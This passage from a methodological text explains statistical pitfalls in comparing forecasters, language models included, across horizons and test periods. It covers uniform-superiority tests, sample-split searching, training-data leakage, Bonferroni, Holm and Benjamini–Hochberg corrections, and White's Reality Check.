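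The Diebold–Mariano test works for one horizon chosen in advance, but applying it separately at many horizons can give confusing results. Quaedvlieg compared two methods of forecasting production workers' earnings at 23 horizons, from two to 24 months. Most of the test statistics favoured one method, but only six were significant on their own, and six others favoured the alternative. He argued that with enough horizons, even the correct model is likely to lose at some horizon by chance.

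### Better at every horizon, or better on average

Quaedvlieg proposed comparing two forecasters over all horizons together. Let μ_h be the expected value of d_t at horizon h, so that a positive μ_h means forecaster 2 is truly better there. He defined two kinds of superiority:

- Uniform superior predictive ability: min(μ₁, …, μ_H) > 0. Forecaster 2 is better at every horizon.
- Average superior predictive ability: w₁μ₁ + … + w_Hμ_H > 0, where the weights w_h add up to 1. Forecaster 2 is better on a weighted average, though it may be worse at some horizons.

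The invented table of models A, B and C in the first section illustrates the difference. If its scores were the true accuracies, A would be uniformly better than B because it is more accurate at seven, 30 and 90 days. Neither A nor C would be uniformly better than the other, because A is more accurate at seven and 30 days and C is more accurate at 90. With equal weights, A has the higher average, 61.0% against 60.3% for C. With 60% of the weight on the 90-day horizon and 20% on each of the others, C has the higher average, 63.4% against 59.8%.

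Evaluators who average accuracy across horizons have to choose the weights before seeing the results. Otherwise they could put all the weight on the best-looking horizon, which would turn the average back into a best-horizon score.

Testing for average superiority is straightforward. It is a Diebold–Mariano test on the weighted average of the differences. For uniform superiority, Quaedvlieg used the smallest of the Diebold–Mariano statistics:

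t_min = min(DM₁, …, DM_H)

If even the smallest is large enough, forecaster 2 appears to be better everywhere. The difficulty lies in deciding what counts as large enough.

### Why the uniform test rejects too often

Quaedvlieg estimated the critical value by resampling the data in blocks, assuming that the two forecasters are equally good at every horizon. Under that assumption, the smallest of many statistics is usually negative, so the critical value is low, and he noted that it could fall below zero.

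Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2023), in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited*, showed that this is the wrong assumption. If Forecaster 2 is only equal at one horizon, it is not uniformly better, even if it is far more accurate at all the others. In that case, the smallest statistic almost always comes from the tied horizon and behaves like a single standard normal variable, so it exceeds the low critical value much more than 5% of the time.

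Assuming independent horizons gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. If the forecasters are equal at all H horizons, each statistic must exceed the critical value with probability 0.05^(1/H) for all of them to do so 5% of the time. If the forecasters are equal at only one horizon and forecaster 2 is far ahead at the others, the false-positive rate becomes 0.05^(1/H).

| Number of independent horizons | Critical value | False-positive rate with a tie at one horizon |
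|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 22% |
| 5 | −0.12 | 55% |
| 10 | −0.65 | 74% |

With ten horizons, the test could declare a forecaster better at all ten even if the forecaster scored slightly worse at every one. Correlation between horizons reduces this error, but the error disappears only if the statistics are all identical.

Monschang and colleagues use the ordinary normal critical value, 1.645 for a 5% test, however many horizons there are. The main idea of the proof is that the smallest statistic can never be larger than DM_h at any horizon h, so it exceeds 1.645 only if DM_h does. If forecaster 2 is not better at horizon h, that happens at most 5% of the time in a large sample. The argument works for any correlation between the horizons. They also prove that the error rate approaches exactly 5% when the forecasters tie at one horizon and forecaster 2 is better at the rest,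 so a lower critical value would not be safe.

Their simulations give the same result. With 1,000 observations and ten horizons, the corrected test has a false-positive rate of 5% when the forecasters tie at one horizon, and a lower rate when they tie at more. Quaedvlieg's version has the intended 5% rate only when they tie at all ten. In a second set of simulations, where the forecasters tie at just one horizon, the false-positive rate of Quaedvlieg's version rises sharply as the number of horizons increases, while the corrected test's rate stays at 5%.

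Quaedvlieg's own simulations had already shown a sign of the problem. In one design, the favoured model was worse at the first horizon and better at all the others, so neither model was uniformly better. His 5% test still found uniform superiority in up to 20% of cases. He attributed this to the disadvantage at the first horizon being small enough to look like random variation.

The correction changes some of Quaedvlieg's conclusions. Monschang and colleagues reanalysed four economic series on which he had compared direct forecasts, which use a separate model for each horizon, with iterated forecasts, which apply a one-month model repeatedly. For two of the series, he had found iterated forecasts significantly better over every range of horizons he tried, each starting at two months and ending somewhere between two and 24. With the corrected critical value, the result was significant only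 for the shortest range. For a third series, he had interpreted negative statistics as evidence for iterated forecasts, but negative values mean that direct forecasts did better. For the fourth, he had found an advantage for direct forecasts, but it was no longer significant over any range. Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2026) published a peer-reviewed version of the correction in the *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics*, which had also published Quaedvlieg's test.

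The corrected test needs strong evidence. If a model is truly better at five horizons and a test at each has an 80% chance of detecting this, all five tests would detect it only about 33% of the time if the tests were independent. Monschang and colleagues acknowledge that uniform superiority will often fail to produce a ranking. For future work, they suggest a weaker definition that sorts each forecaster's expected losses from smallest to largest and compares the running totals. By this definition, a forecaster with losses of 0.20, 0.14 and 0.24 at three successive horizons would beat one with 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, even though it is worse at the first horizon.

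If a forecaster must pass a test at every horizon, we don't need to correct further for the number of horizons, because extra horizons only make passing harder. A forecaster judged by its best horizon has to do well at only one, so each extra horizon adds another chance of a false positive.

### Searching over horizons and intervals

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, developed a test for the claim that one forecaster beats another at some horizon, even if only for part of the time. They wanted to know whether data on individual prices helped to forecast British inflation at any horizon from one to 24 months. Their forecasts came from decision trees, not language models, but someone who looks through a table of language-model scores for the best horizon and test period is making the same kind of search.

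Their null hypothesis is that the new forecast is no better than the benchmark in any month at any horizon. For each horizon and each interval of six to 12 months, they calculate

T = S / (L^(1/2 − γ) × Q^γ)

where S is the sum of the differences in absolute error over the interval, L is its length in months and Q is the sum of squared deviations from the average difference. The scan statistic is the largest T. With 215 months of data, there are 1,449 intervals and 24 horizons, which makes 34,776 combinations.

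The exponent γ controls how strongly each result is scaled by its estimated variability. Full standardisation would use γ = 0.5, but in an interval of only six months the estimated variability can be very small by chance, which makes an ordinary result look extreme. Chen and colleagues chose γ = 0.1 after larger values produced too many false positives in simulations.

To estimate how large the maximum could be by luck, the test multiplies each month's deviations from the interval average by a random number and repeats the whole search. Every horizon gets the same random number in a given month, which preserves the correlation between horizons. If the differences are also correlated over time, so are the random numbers. The p-value is essentially the share of these artificial searches that produce a larger maximum than the real data. Because each artificial search covers all 34,776 combinations,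 the test accounts for the amount of searching.

The scan tests supported including the price-data forecast in a combined forecast. On its own, the price-data forecast was worse than a simple benchmark at every horizon before 2020. Afterwards it was better at nearly every horizon, with the largest gains at long horizons.

A significant scan result shows that the new forecast was better for at least one time and horizon, but not that it was better overall. The test can even find each of two forecasters significantly better than the other if they are good at different times or horizons. The largest gain is also likely to be an overestimate, since it was picked from thousands. For their final comparison, Chen and colleagues averaged the differences over all 24 horizons and tested fixed periods before and after 2020. Adding the price-data forecast to the combined forecast significantly improved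 it only in the later period.

### Telling specialisation from luck

Choosing a model by its score at one horizon is reasonable if the user's needs determined the horizon beforehand. A company that sets its budget three months ahead needs 90-day forecasts and may not care how accurate a model is at seven days. Quaedvlieg notes that people may want different models for short, medium and long horizons. Fixing the horizon in advance removes one source of selection bias, but picking the best of several models at that horizon still inflates the winner's score. In the example of ten equal models, a user who always meant to use the long horizon would see a top score of about 70% instead of 55%.

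A high score at one horizon could reflect a real strength even if nobody fixed the horizon in advance. The right test is to compare the model's lead at that horizon with its lead at the others. Suppose a model leads a rival by six points at 90 days and by three points at seven days, with a standard error of three points for each lead. This is very weak evidence that the model specialises in long horizons, even though only the 90-day lead is significant at the 5% level. The two leads differ by only three points, and the standard error of that difference is 4.2 points if the leads are independent.

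The contrast in the stock study is stronger. GLM-5.3 led the trained 30B model by 5.1 points on long horizons and trailed it by 7.5 on short ones, a difference of 12.6 points. If we assume the largest possible standard deviations and independent errors, the standard error of this difference is 7.2 points, which puts it about 1.8 standard errors from zero. Smaller, more realistic standard deviations would increase that number. The trained 8B model was also weaker on long horizons, which suggests the training may have helped more with short ones.

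The true standard error could be larger than this calculation implies, because tasks from the same weeks depend on the same market movements. The contrast also stood out only after the results were in. GLM-5.3 beat the 30B model on tasks labelled easy, 70.9 to 67.3, but lost on hard ones, 27.4 to 37.1. If the long-horizon tasks included more easy ones, its apparent strength at long horizons could partly reflect its strength on easy tasks.

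An isolated high score is suspicious, because a model that is really good at 90-day forecasts should probably do well at 60 days too. But if the two horizons cover the same events, a model that does well at one by luck will also tend to do well at the other. With a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring horizons, as in Quaedvlieg's simulations, the second good score adds very little evidence of skill.

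New events at the same horizon are much better evidence, but it takes many of them to confirm a small advantage. Suppose two models are each right about 50% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Detecting a true five-point difference at one horizon with 80% probability takes about 800 independent questions. Showing that the lead is five points larger at one horizon than at another takes about 1,600 questions at each horizon. Collecting that many can be slow at long horizons, since a year contains only two six-month windows that don't overlap.

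## Choosing among test periods

After choosing a horizon, a tester still has to choose which dates the questions come from. Econometricians face the same decision when they estimate a forecasting method on the first part of a historical record and score it on the rest, because there is no accepted rule for where to split the record. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, analysed the effect of trying many splits and reporting the most favourable one.

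### Searching for the best split

In the simplest case, a benchmark always forecasts zero and a rival forecasts the average of all observations so far. If the series' true mean is zero, the rival has no advantage.

Let ρ be the share of the record that the researcher sets aside for the first estimate. The test statistic takes the benchmark's squared errors minus the rival's, adds them up over the rest of the record and divides by the variance of the forecast errors. If there is nothing to predict and the sample is large, the statistic has the same distribution as

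√(1 − ρ) × (Z₁² − Z₂²) + ln ρ

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. The first part averages zero. The second part, ln ρ, is negative, and it is the average penalty the rival pays for estimating a number that is really zero. For a single split chosen in advance, this formula gives a valid p-value.

Now suppose the researcher tries every split from 10% to 90% of the record and keeps the smallest p-value. The table shows how often this produces a false positive when the rival has one or five useless extra predictors. The last column gives the p-value the best split would need to restore the intended rate.

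| Intended false-positive rate | Actual rate, one extra predictor | Actual rate, five extra predictors | Smallest p-value needed, one extra predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 14.8% | 22.0% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 25.8% | 38.0% | 2.9% |

With one extra predictor, searching over evaluation periods gives about as many false positives at the 5% level as three independent tests. Overlap between the periods limits the number of false positives. All the periods end on the last day of the record, so a lucky run near the end improves the results for all of them.

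The overlap also explains why false positives cluster in short, late periods. The last 90% and the last 80% of a record share most of their observations. If we compare two forecasters by their average difference in error, and the differences are independent, the results for these two periods have a correlation of 0.94. For the last 20% and the last 10%, the correlation is only 0.71. Moving the split by the same amount therefore introduces much more new random variation near the end of the record than near the beginning. Hansen and Timmermann found that searching only the splits between 80% and 90% pushes the false-positive rate above 10%.

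The test is most likely to detect a true improvement when the split comes early, because this leaves a longer evaluation period with more evidence. An advantage that appears only in a short period at the end of the record is more likely to be luck than one that appears over most of it.

To correct for this, Hansen and Timmermann propose treating the smallest p-value as a test statistic. They simulate many records with nothing to predict, search each one for its smallest p-value, and find the value that only 5% of these minimums fall below. They use p-values instead of raw statistics because the formula's centre and spread change with ρ, so the same value may be unusual at one split and ordinary at another.

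They applied this test to monthly American stock returns from 1926 to 2010. One model predicted returns from the gap between the yields of lower-rated and higher-rated corporate bonds. It looked successful only if the evaluation started between the early 1950s and the early 1970s. Its smallest p-value was 3.4%, which is not significant even at the 10% level after the correction. A second model used dividend yields, and its smallest p-value, below 0.1%, remained significant after the correction.

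No single person has to carry out a search like this. If many researchers each try one split and the field remembers the favourable results, the reported p-values are too small for the same reason.

### What carries over to a language model

A language model usually stays the same throughout a test instead of being re-estimated after each question, so there is no estimation sample, no penalty of ln ρ and no reason to expect exactly 14.8% false positives. But the tester still chooses when the test starts, and evaluation periods with the same end date still overlap.

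Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, studied a case closer to this one, in which researchers estimate forecasting methods on a moving window of recent data. A longer window leaves fewer observations for evaluation, so choosing the window also chooses the test period. In simulations with 200 observations, searching every window length from 30 to 170 with a nominal 5% test gave a false-positive rate of 17.5% to 25.3%, depending on the type of test. Trying only five window lengths still gave a rate above 13%.

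One of Rossi and Inoue's results applies almost directly to two fixed language models. When neither method is a special case of the other, estimation error can drop out in large samples, leaving the Diebold–Mariano statistic, which works the same way for two fixed models. If the tester tries every start date between 15% and 85% of the way through the record, the largest statistic has to exceed 2.75 for a two-sided 5% test, instead of the usual 1.96. A statistic of 2.75 has an ordinary p-value of 0.6%. Rossi and Inoue also offer a test that uses the average absolute statistic over all the start dates, which has to exceed 1.74.

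These thresholds are for deciding whether one model is better than another. The effect on a quoted accuracy is easier to see in an example. A model answers 100 questions in each quarter of a year, and its underlying accuracy is 60% throughout:

| How the tester picks the period | Average reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole year, chosen in advance | 60.0% |
| Latest quarter, chosen in advance | 60.0% |
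| Best start date, always ending in December | 62.2% |
| Best single quarter | 65.0% |

With a fixed end date, the tester can report the latest quarter, the latest two, the latest three or the whole year. The latest quarter gives the highest figure 38% of the time and the whole year 25%, so picking the highest figure again favours the short, late period. Choosing the best single quarter inflates the score more than twice as much as choosing among these four periods, because the quarters don't overlap. Allowing any run of consecutive quarters would not inflate it further, since an average over several quarters can't be higher than the best of them.

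### Periods the model may have seen

The discussion so far assumes that periods differ only by luck. For a language model, some periods may also contain events that the model read about in training. A tester who looks for the best period will then tend to find one of these periods.

Suppose the model in the example has seen some of the answers for one quarter, which raises its accuracy there from 60% to 70%. That quarter gets the highest score about 84% of the time, or over 99% of the time with 400 questions per quarter. More questions reduce the part of the inflation that comes from luck, but they also make the quarter with leaked answers more likely to be chosen.

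Starting the test just after the model's stated training cutoff may not prevent leakage, because stated cutoffs are unreliable. Developers publish them to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes patchy, and a date may cover only the main training data and not the feedback collected later. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When asked about a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, the model answered that it had no information about one. When a hidden instruction gave its cutoff as November 2023, it answered with the correct date, 15 November. This does not prove leakage, because newspapers had discussed a possible November meeting in October and the model could have guessed the day. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date, which is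 a strict limit as long as nobody adds later facts to its standing instructions.

Some researchers instead tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, checked whether this works. They gave three open-weight models the current American interest rate, inflation and growth figures and asked for a forecast of each a year ahead. The prompt told the model to use no knowledge from the three years before the forecast date. A second version contained the same figures but claimed that the date was 15 February 2030. A model that ignored the forbidden knowledge should give the same forecasts in both cases, because it would rely only on the figures and some general economics.

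They repeated this for 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025, with 100 forecasts per date for each version. All three models failed the test for all three economic variables. After a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, the largest p-value was still below 0.0001. A second test moved the knowledge limit to the forecast date, and every model failed that too.

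The gaps were widest around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. Given figures from November 2008, all three models produced lower forecasts under the true date than under the fake one, mostly because they recognised the start of a recession. One Qwen3 answer dated August 2008 cited the sharp fall in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009" as the reason for its inflation forecast.

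That answer used the future, but most of the answers that Eliseev and Seleznev read did not do so openly. Many relied on events from shortly before the forecast date, such as the pandemic in a forecast from May 2021. The second test allows this, but relying on such events can still make a backtest misleading, because the model knows the background to 2021 in great detail from its training data and won't know the background to next year nearly as well. The date itself may also affect a model's forecasts. Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month in the prompt, but too little to explain most of the gaps. The tests compare forecasts with each other and do not measure how much accuracy the extra knowledge adds.

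### How much leakage adds to a score

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, measured the gain by planting leaks. They continued training two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens of text, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents stated the outcomes for the first copy but not for the second. One document per question lowered the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01 relative to the second's. Sixteen lowered it by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. Questions with no documents showed no difference.

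Even a faint memory of the outcome can greatly reduce a forecast's error. A leak that moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome multiplies the error by (1 − w) and the squared error by (1 − w)², so moving halfway removes 75% of the squared error. Suppose a forecaster without the leak gives 20% to something that then happens. The squared error is 0.64, and a halfway leak raises the forecast to 60% and cuts the squared error to 0.16. If the forecast without the leak was already 90%, the same leak reduces the squared error by less than 0.01. In the planted test, the gain from 64 documents was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

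Leaks help most in periods full of surprises, which are also the periods in which good forecasts look most impressive. A model that does unusually well on questions from 2008 or 2020 may have learned what happened from its training data.

A better score on older questions does not prove that a model has seen the answers. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' stated cutoffs. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the human crowd. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to recency, the legitimate advantage of knowing more about the months just before an event. They also prove that scores alone can never separate recency from leakage. Separating them requires an outside reference, such as a comparable model that cannot have seen the answers.

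With references of this kind, they found one sign of leakage in the leading models they tested. GPT-5.5's lead over live forecasts from two related models dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), but only 60 questions came from before the cutoff. A separate comparison with models from other developers showed no significant drop for GPT-5.5 or three other models at their own cutoffs, though it could easily have missed effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.11. GLM-5.3's stock-forecasting score fell suddenly in the last test period, which could likewise be due to leakage, recency or a harder market.

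Limiting a test to questions that resolved within a certain period can leak answers, even to a model with no memory of the events. One dataset of questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A "no" could not be final until 2036, so the question could be in the dataset only if the answer was "yes". Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the dataset's questions and at least 10% of those in another dataset. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related problem, because newspapers rarely report that nothing happened. On one such set, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

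When a tester compares several models, the safest common test period starts after the newest model's release. If each model were tested on a separate period after its own release, some could get easier questions than others. However, the common period may be very short, which makes scores noisier and makes it easier to find a high score by chance when searching through many results.

### Trading strategies over longer periods

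Research on language models as stock traders shows how fragile results from short periods can be. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists the tests behind earlier claims of success. The strategy FinMem was tested on five stocks over six months, FinAgent on six stocks over six months, and TradingAgents on three stocks over three months. The longest test listed covered 100 stocks over two years.

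They first re-ran FinMem on four of its stocks over the original period, from October 2022 to April 2023. The table gives total returns:

| Stock | FinMem as first reported | Re-run with GPT-4o-mini | Re-run with GPT-4o | Buying and holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 61.8% | 19.9% | 5.3% | −20.5% |
| Netflix | 36.4% | 32.5% | 16.2% | 43.1% |
| Amazon | 4.9% | 2.8% | −20.1% | −13.3% |
| Microsoft | 23.3% | −7.1% | 12.8% | 21.2% |

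Most of the original advantage came from Tesla. On the other three stocks, the reported returns averaged 21.5%, against 17.0% for holding the shares. The re-runs covered the same period but did worse than reported on every stock, so the choice of dates can't explain the drop. Differences in set-up might explain it. For example, the earlier studies did not state their exact trading costs.

Li and colleagues then built FINSABER, a backtesting system that covers two decades and more than 100 stocks, including companies that later left the market. In these longer and broader tests, the advantages that earlier studies had reported shrank considerably. The strategies were too cautious when the market rose and took heavy losses when it fell. Extending one of the short tests by just two months also changed the results substantially.

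Leakage is unlikely to explain the decline, because the longer backtest includes many years covered by the models' training data, which should have helped them. The new test also has more stocks, however, and several of the earlier studies had used famous winners such as Tesla and Amazon, so the longer period may not account for the whole decline. The decline also does not show that anyone searched for a good period. A six-month test of a handful of stocks is noisy enough to give a misleading result on the first try, and strategies with lucky first tests are more likely to attract attention.

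### The case for recent periods

If a model's accuracy never changed, the best estimate would come from the longest clean period available. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, found that accuracy does change, often enough to make old scores a poor guide. They tested 19 open-source models on 12 datasets with dated examples, such as patents, medical abstracts and reports of software vulnerabilities. For each year or month, they predicted every model's score using only its earlier scores. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

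| Prediction | Next year's score | Next month's score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Latest score only | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Chronos-2 | **1.94** | **1.34** |

Using only the latest year reduced the error by about a third compared with averaging all past years. Chronos-2, a general-purpose model for forecasting time series, did only slightly better than using the latest year alone.

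Recent scores also helped with choosing a model. With annual data, choosing by the latest score or with Chronos-2 identified the following year's best model more often than choosing by the long-run average did, and roughly halved the share of choices more than two points worse than the best available. The long-run average failed most severely on a task of sorting scientific papers by subject. It favored Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 years, although a Qwen3 model was the best in ten of them, because Llama's lead in the early years kept its average highest long after Qwen3 had overtaken it.

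With monthly data, however, the latest score was worse than the long-run average for choosing a model, even though it predicted the scores better. Thomas and colleagues trace this to errors that all the models share, which affect the predicted scores but not the order of the models. Once they removed the shared part, the latest month's improvement over the long-run average fell from 19.8% to 3.3%. Chronos-2's improvement fell from 38.2% to 23.3%, which was still large enough to improve the choice of model as well.

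Leakage could produce similar patterns, since old examples are more likely to be in the training data. To check this, Thomas and colleagues used LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with dated problems. The latest month's score beat the long-run average by 45.1%, and still by 39.0% when they kept only months after each model's training cutoff.

The 12 datasets test classification, summarisation and question answering on existing text, not forecasting. Most have thousands of examples a year, so their annual scores contain little sampling noise. In a forecasting test with 100 questions per quarter and an accuracy of 60%, sampling noise alone causes an average error of 3.9 points in the quarterly score, which is more than the total error of the long-run average in the table. Pooling four quarters would halve this noise. For forecasting questions, a moderately long recent period or a weighted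 average therefore seems a better choice than the latest quarter alone.

A recent test period can also make a new model look more accurate than it will be later, because the period is close to the end of the model's training data. If recency works as Zhang and Stadie describe, a model without a search tool will do worse as its training data gets older, and someone who plans to use it for a year should expect lower accuracy than its first few months suggest.

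### A rule set in advance and a period picked for its result

Thomas and colleagues favour recent data, while Hansen and Timmermann warn that short, late periods produce the most false positives. The two findings are compatible because the warning applies to a researcher who looks at many periods and keeps the best. Thomas and colleagues apply the same rule to every model and every year, without using the score they are trying to predict.

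Two testers could therefore publish the same figure for the latest quarter and deserve different amounts of trust. If the first chose that quarter beforehand and the second chose it because it was the best of four, only the second tester's figure is inflated on average, by about five points in the example above.

A recency rule still leaves choices open. "The last six months" and "the last nine months" are both reasonable, but a tester who tries both and keeps the better result is doing a small search over test periods. So is a tester who tries several rates for discounting old scores in a weighted average and keeps the best. A tester who wants to learn from several periods can do so openly by using a threshold that corrects for the search, like Rossi and Inoue's. When they applied their corrected tests to exchange rates, they found more evidence of predictability than the usual single window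 had shown, because the models worked best with short windows. Their test can therefore find a real advantage that a badly chosen fixed period would miss.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several periods that don't overlap, which helps to expose a forecaster that gambles on one big event. If each of three periods depends on a different even-odds event, such a forecaster has a 50% chance of scoring very well in any one period but only a 12.5% chance of doing so in all three. The forecast dates have to change along with the questions. Three sets of questions about different months of 2025, all with forecasts dated September 2024, would still depend on the same presidential election.

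## Statistical corrections on the same data

A tester who has already looked at every model, horizon and test period has no unused questions for a fresh score, but can still correct for the search. Some methods require stronger evidence to call a cell better than a baseline. Others lower the winning score to a more realistic estimate.

### Raising the bar for every cell

In the earlier grid, all 200 cells have a true accuracy of 60%, and each cell's score comes from 100 questions and has a standard error of 4.9 points. Suppose a tester compares each cell with a 60% baseline, using a one-sided 5% test. A cell passes if it scores above 60 + 1.645 × 4.9, or about 68%. No cell is better than the baseline, so every pass is a false positive, and on average ten of the 200 cells pass.

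The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Each cell then needs a p-value below 0.05/200 = 0.00025, which corresponds to a score of about 77%. The best cell's expected score of 73.5% falls short of that. Its ordinary p-value of 0.003 would be convincing for a single planned test, but multiplying by 200 gives a corrected p-value of about 0.6.

Bonferroni controls the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive across all the tests. That chance is never more than the sum of the tests' separate chances of a false positive, which here is 200 × 0.00025, or 5%. This is true however the cells are correlated.

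Holm's method controls the same error rate as the Bonferroni correction and never finds fewer differences. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/K, the second with 0.05/(K − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The thresholds can rise because each cell that passes leaves one fewer that could still produce a false positive.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It compares the p-value at rank k with 0.05 × k/K, finds the last one that is within its limit, and accepts that result and every one ranked above it. The table applies all three methods to five invented p-values:

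| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| **Results accepted** | | **1** | **2** | **4** |

The false discovery rate suits a tester who is shortlisting cells for further study and can tolerate a few mistakes. A tester who plans to quote a single cell needs the family-wise rate, because the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee applies to the list as a whole. That guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a certain way. A version that works for any relationship divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is about 5.9 for 200 cells.

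Strict corrections miss many real differences. A cell with an underlying accuracy of 70% is ten points above the baseline, but with 100 questions it passes the Bonferroni threshold only about 5% of the time. With 400 questions per cell, the threshold falls to about 68.5%, and the same cell passes nearly three-quarters of the time. If 20 of the 200 cells were this good and the rest had 60% accuracy, Bonferroni would detect about 15 of the 20. Benjamini–Hochberg would detect about 19, along with roughly one false positive. With 100 questions per cell, either method would detect one or two.

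### Resampling whole events

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when errors are correlated. If every pair of cells had a correlation of 0.5, a bar of 75.7% would be enough to keep the family-wise rate at 5%. In a real grid the correlations are unknown and vary from pair to pair. A bootstrap accounts for them without estimating each one, by resampling the real results many times.

The version below tests whether the best cell in a grid beats a baseline. It uses the event as its unit, so all the questions about one interest-rate decision stay together.

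1. For each event, record how much better or worse than the baseline every model did at every horizon.
2. Average these differences within each cell and note the largest average, V.
3. Within each test period, draw events at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original. Each draw brings along the results of all the models at all the horizons.
4. Recompute every cell's average from the drawn events and subtract that cell's original average. Note the largest of these differences, V*.
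5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which V* is at least as large as V.

Suppose three cells have average leads over the baseline of 8, 3 and −2 points, so V is 8. In one artificial sample, their average leads are 11, 1 and 2. Subtracting the original averages leaves 3, −2 and 4, so V* is 4. Because this is less than V, this repetition does not count against the winner. The subtraction removes each cell's apparent advantage and leaves only noise, so V* is the kind of lead the best cell would typically have if none of the cells were really better than the baseline.

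Drawing whole events preserves the correlations between cells. If a surprising decision lowered every model's accuracy at every horizon, it does so again each time it is drawn. Resampling each cell separately would lose these correlations and set the bar too high. Treating five questions about the same decision as five separate draws would set the bar too low, because each cell's score would look more certain than it is.

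Events can also be related over time, as when 90-day forecast windows overlap. The usual remedy is to resample blocks of consecutive events. Blocks need to be long enough to contain the dependence, but longer blocks mean fewer separate ones. If every question in the test depends on one presidential election, no resampling scheme can show how the models would have scored had the other candidate won.

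Even with only two forecasters, the result can depend on how the test allows for dependence. In *ForeComp*, Shin and Schor (2026) compared professional forecasts of American output growth with a no-change forecast over 40 quarters. The difference in accuracy was significant at the 5% level under three standard versions of the Diebold–Mariano test, but not under four versions designed to be more reliable in short, dependent samples. They recommend trusting the second group because their simulations show that the standard versions can produce far too many false positives in short samples.

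### Testing the best model against a baseline

Four established methods build on comparisons like these, and they address different questions:

| Method | Question |
|---|---|
| Reality Check | Is any model better than the baseline? |
| Superior predictive ability test | The same, with less influence from poor or noisy models |
| Model Confidence Set | Which models could still be the best? |
| Multiple comparisons with the best | How far could each model be from the best of the others? |

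The five steps above are essentially the Reality Check, which White (2000) developed for economic forecasts in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*. He tried to predict daily returns on the S&P 500 share index from 29 technical indicators, such as recent momentum. He built a model from every possible combination of three indicators, 3,654 in all. The baseline used only the average of past returns.

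Over 758 trading days from 1991 to 1994, the best model predicted the direction of the market correctly 54.7% of the time, against 50.8% for the baseline. Treating it as the only model tested gives a p-value of 0.0036. White's Reality Check, which accounts for all 3,654 models tested, gives 0.204, so a lead this large is unremarkable for the best of so many models. A Bonferroni correction would multiply 0.0036 by 3,654, giving the maximum p-value of 1. The Reality Check is less severe because many of the models made similar forecasts. As White added models one by one, the p-value rose only gradually, and it dropped when a new model took the lead.

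The method also lets several research groups add models to the same search. A new group needs the data, the baseline and the random draws, plus the largest result so far in the real data and in each artificial sample, but it does not need anyone else's forecasts. In principle, a forecasting leaderboard could update its p-value this way whenever someone submits a model.

The Reality Check loses power when the search includes poor models. It subtracts each model's own average, so a model that trails the baseline by 20 points is treated as if it matched the baseline. That model's noise then helps set the threshold for significance, though the model had no realistic chance of winning. Masini, Medeiros and Mendes (2021), in *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting*, note that Peter Hansen demonstrated this weakness in 2005. His test of superior predictive ability divides each model's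 lead by its standard error and prevents models that did clearly worse than the baseline from raising the threshold. With 100 events, a model counts as clearly worse if it is more than about 1.75 standard errors behind.

Dividing by the standard error matters when horizons have different numbers of questions. In the earlier example of ten models at two horizons, the standard error is 2.4 points for short-horizon scores and 9.9 for long-horizon scores. If the errors are independent and the test uses raw leads over each horizon's true accuracy, the noisy long-horizon scores raise the threshold to about 25 points for every cell. Dividing each lead by its standard error lowers the threshold for a short-horizon cell to about seven points.

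A significant result from either test means that at least one model beats the baseline. The top model may still be no better than the second or third. The result also depends on the baseline, which the tester has to choose beforehand. For example, two groups of economists once disagreed about whether a "no-change" forecast of American inflation was hard to beat. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011) explain in *The Model Confidence Set* that one group's forecast repeated the inflation rate over the last month, while the other's repeated the rate over the last year.

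### Finding the models that could be best

A user who has to pick one of several good models may not care about a baseline. The Model Confidence Set is a group of models that contains the best one with a chosen probability, usually 90% or 95%. It works by elimination:

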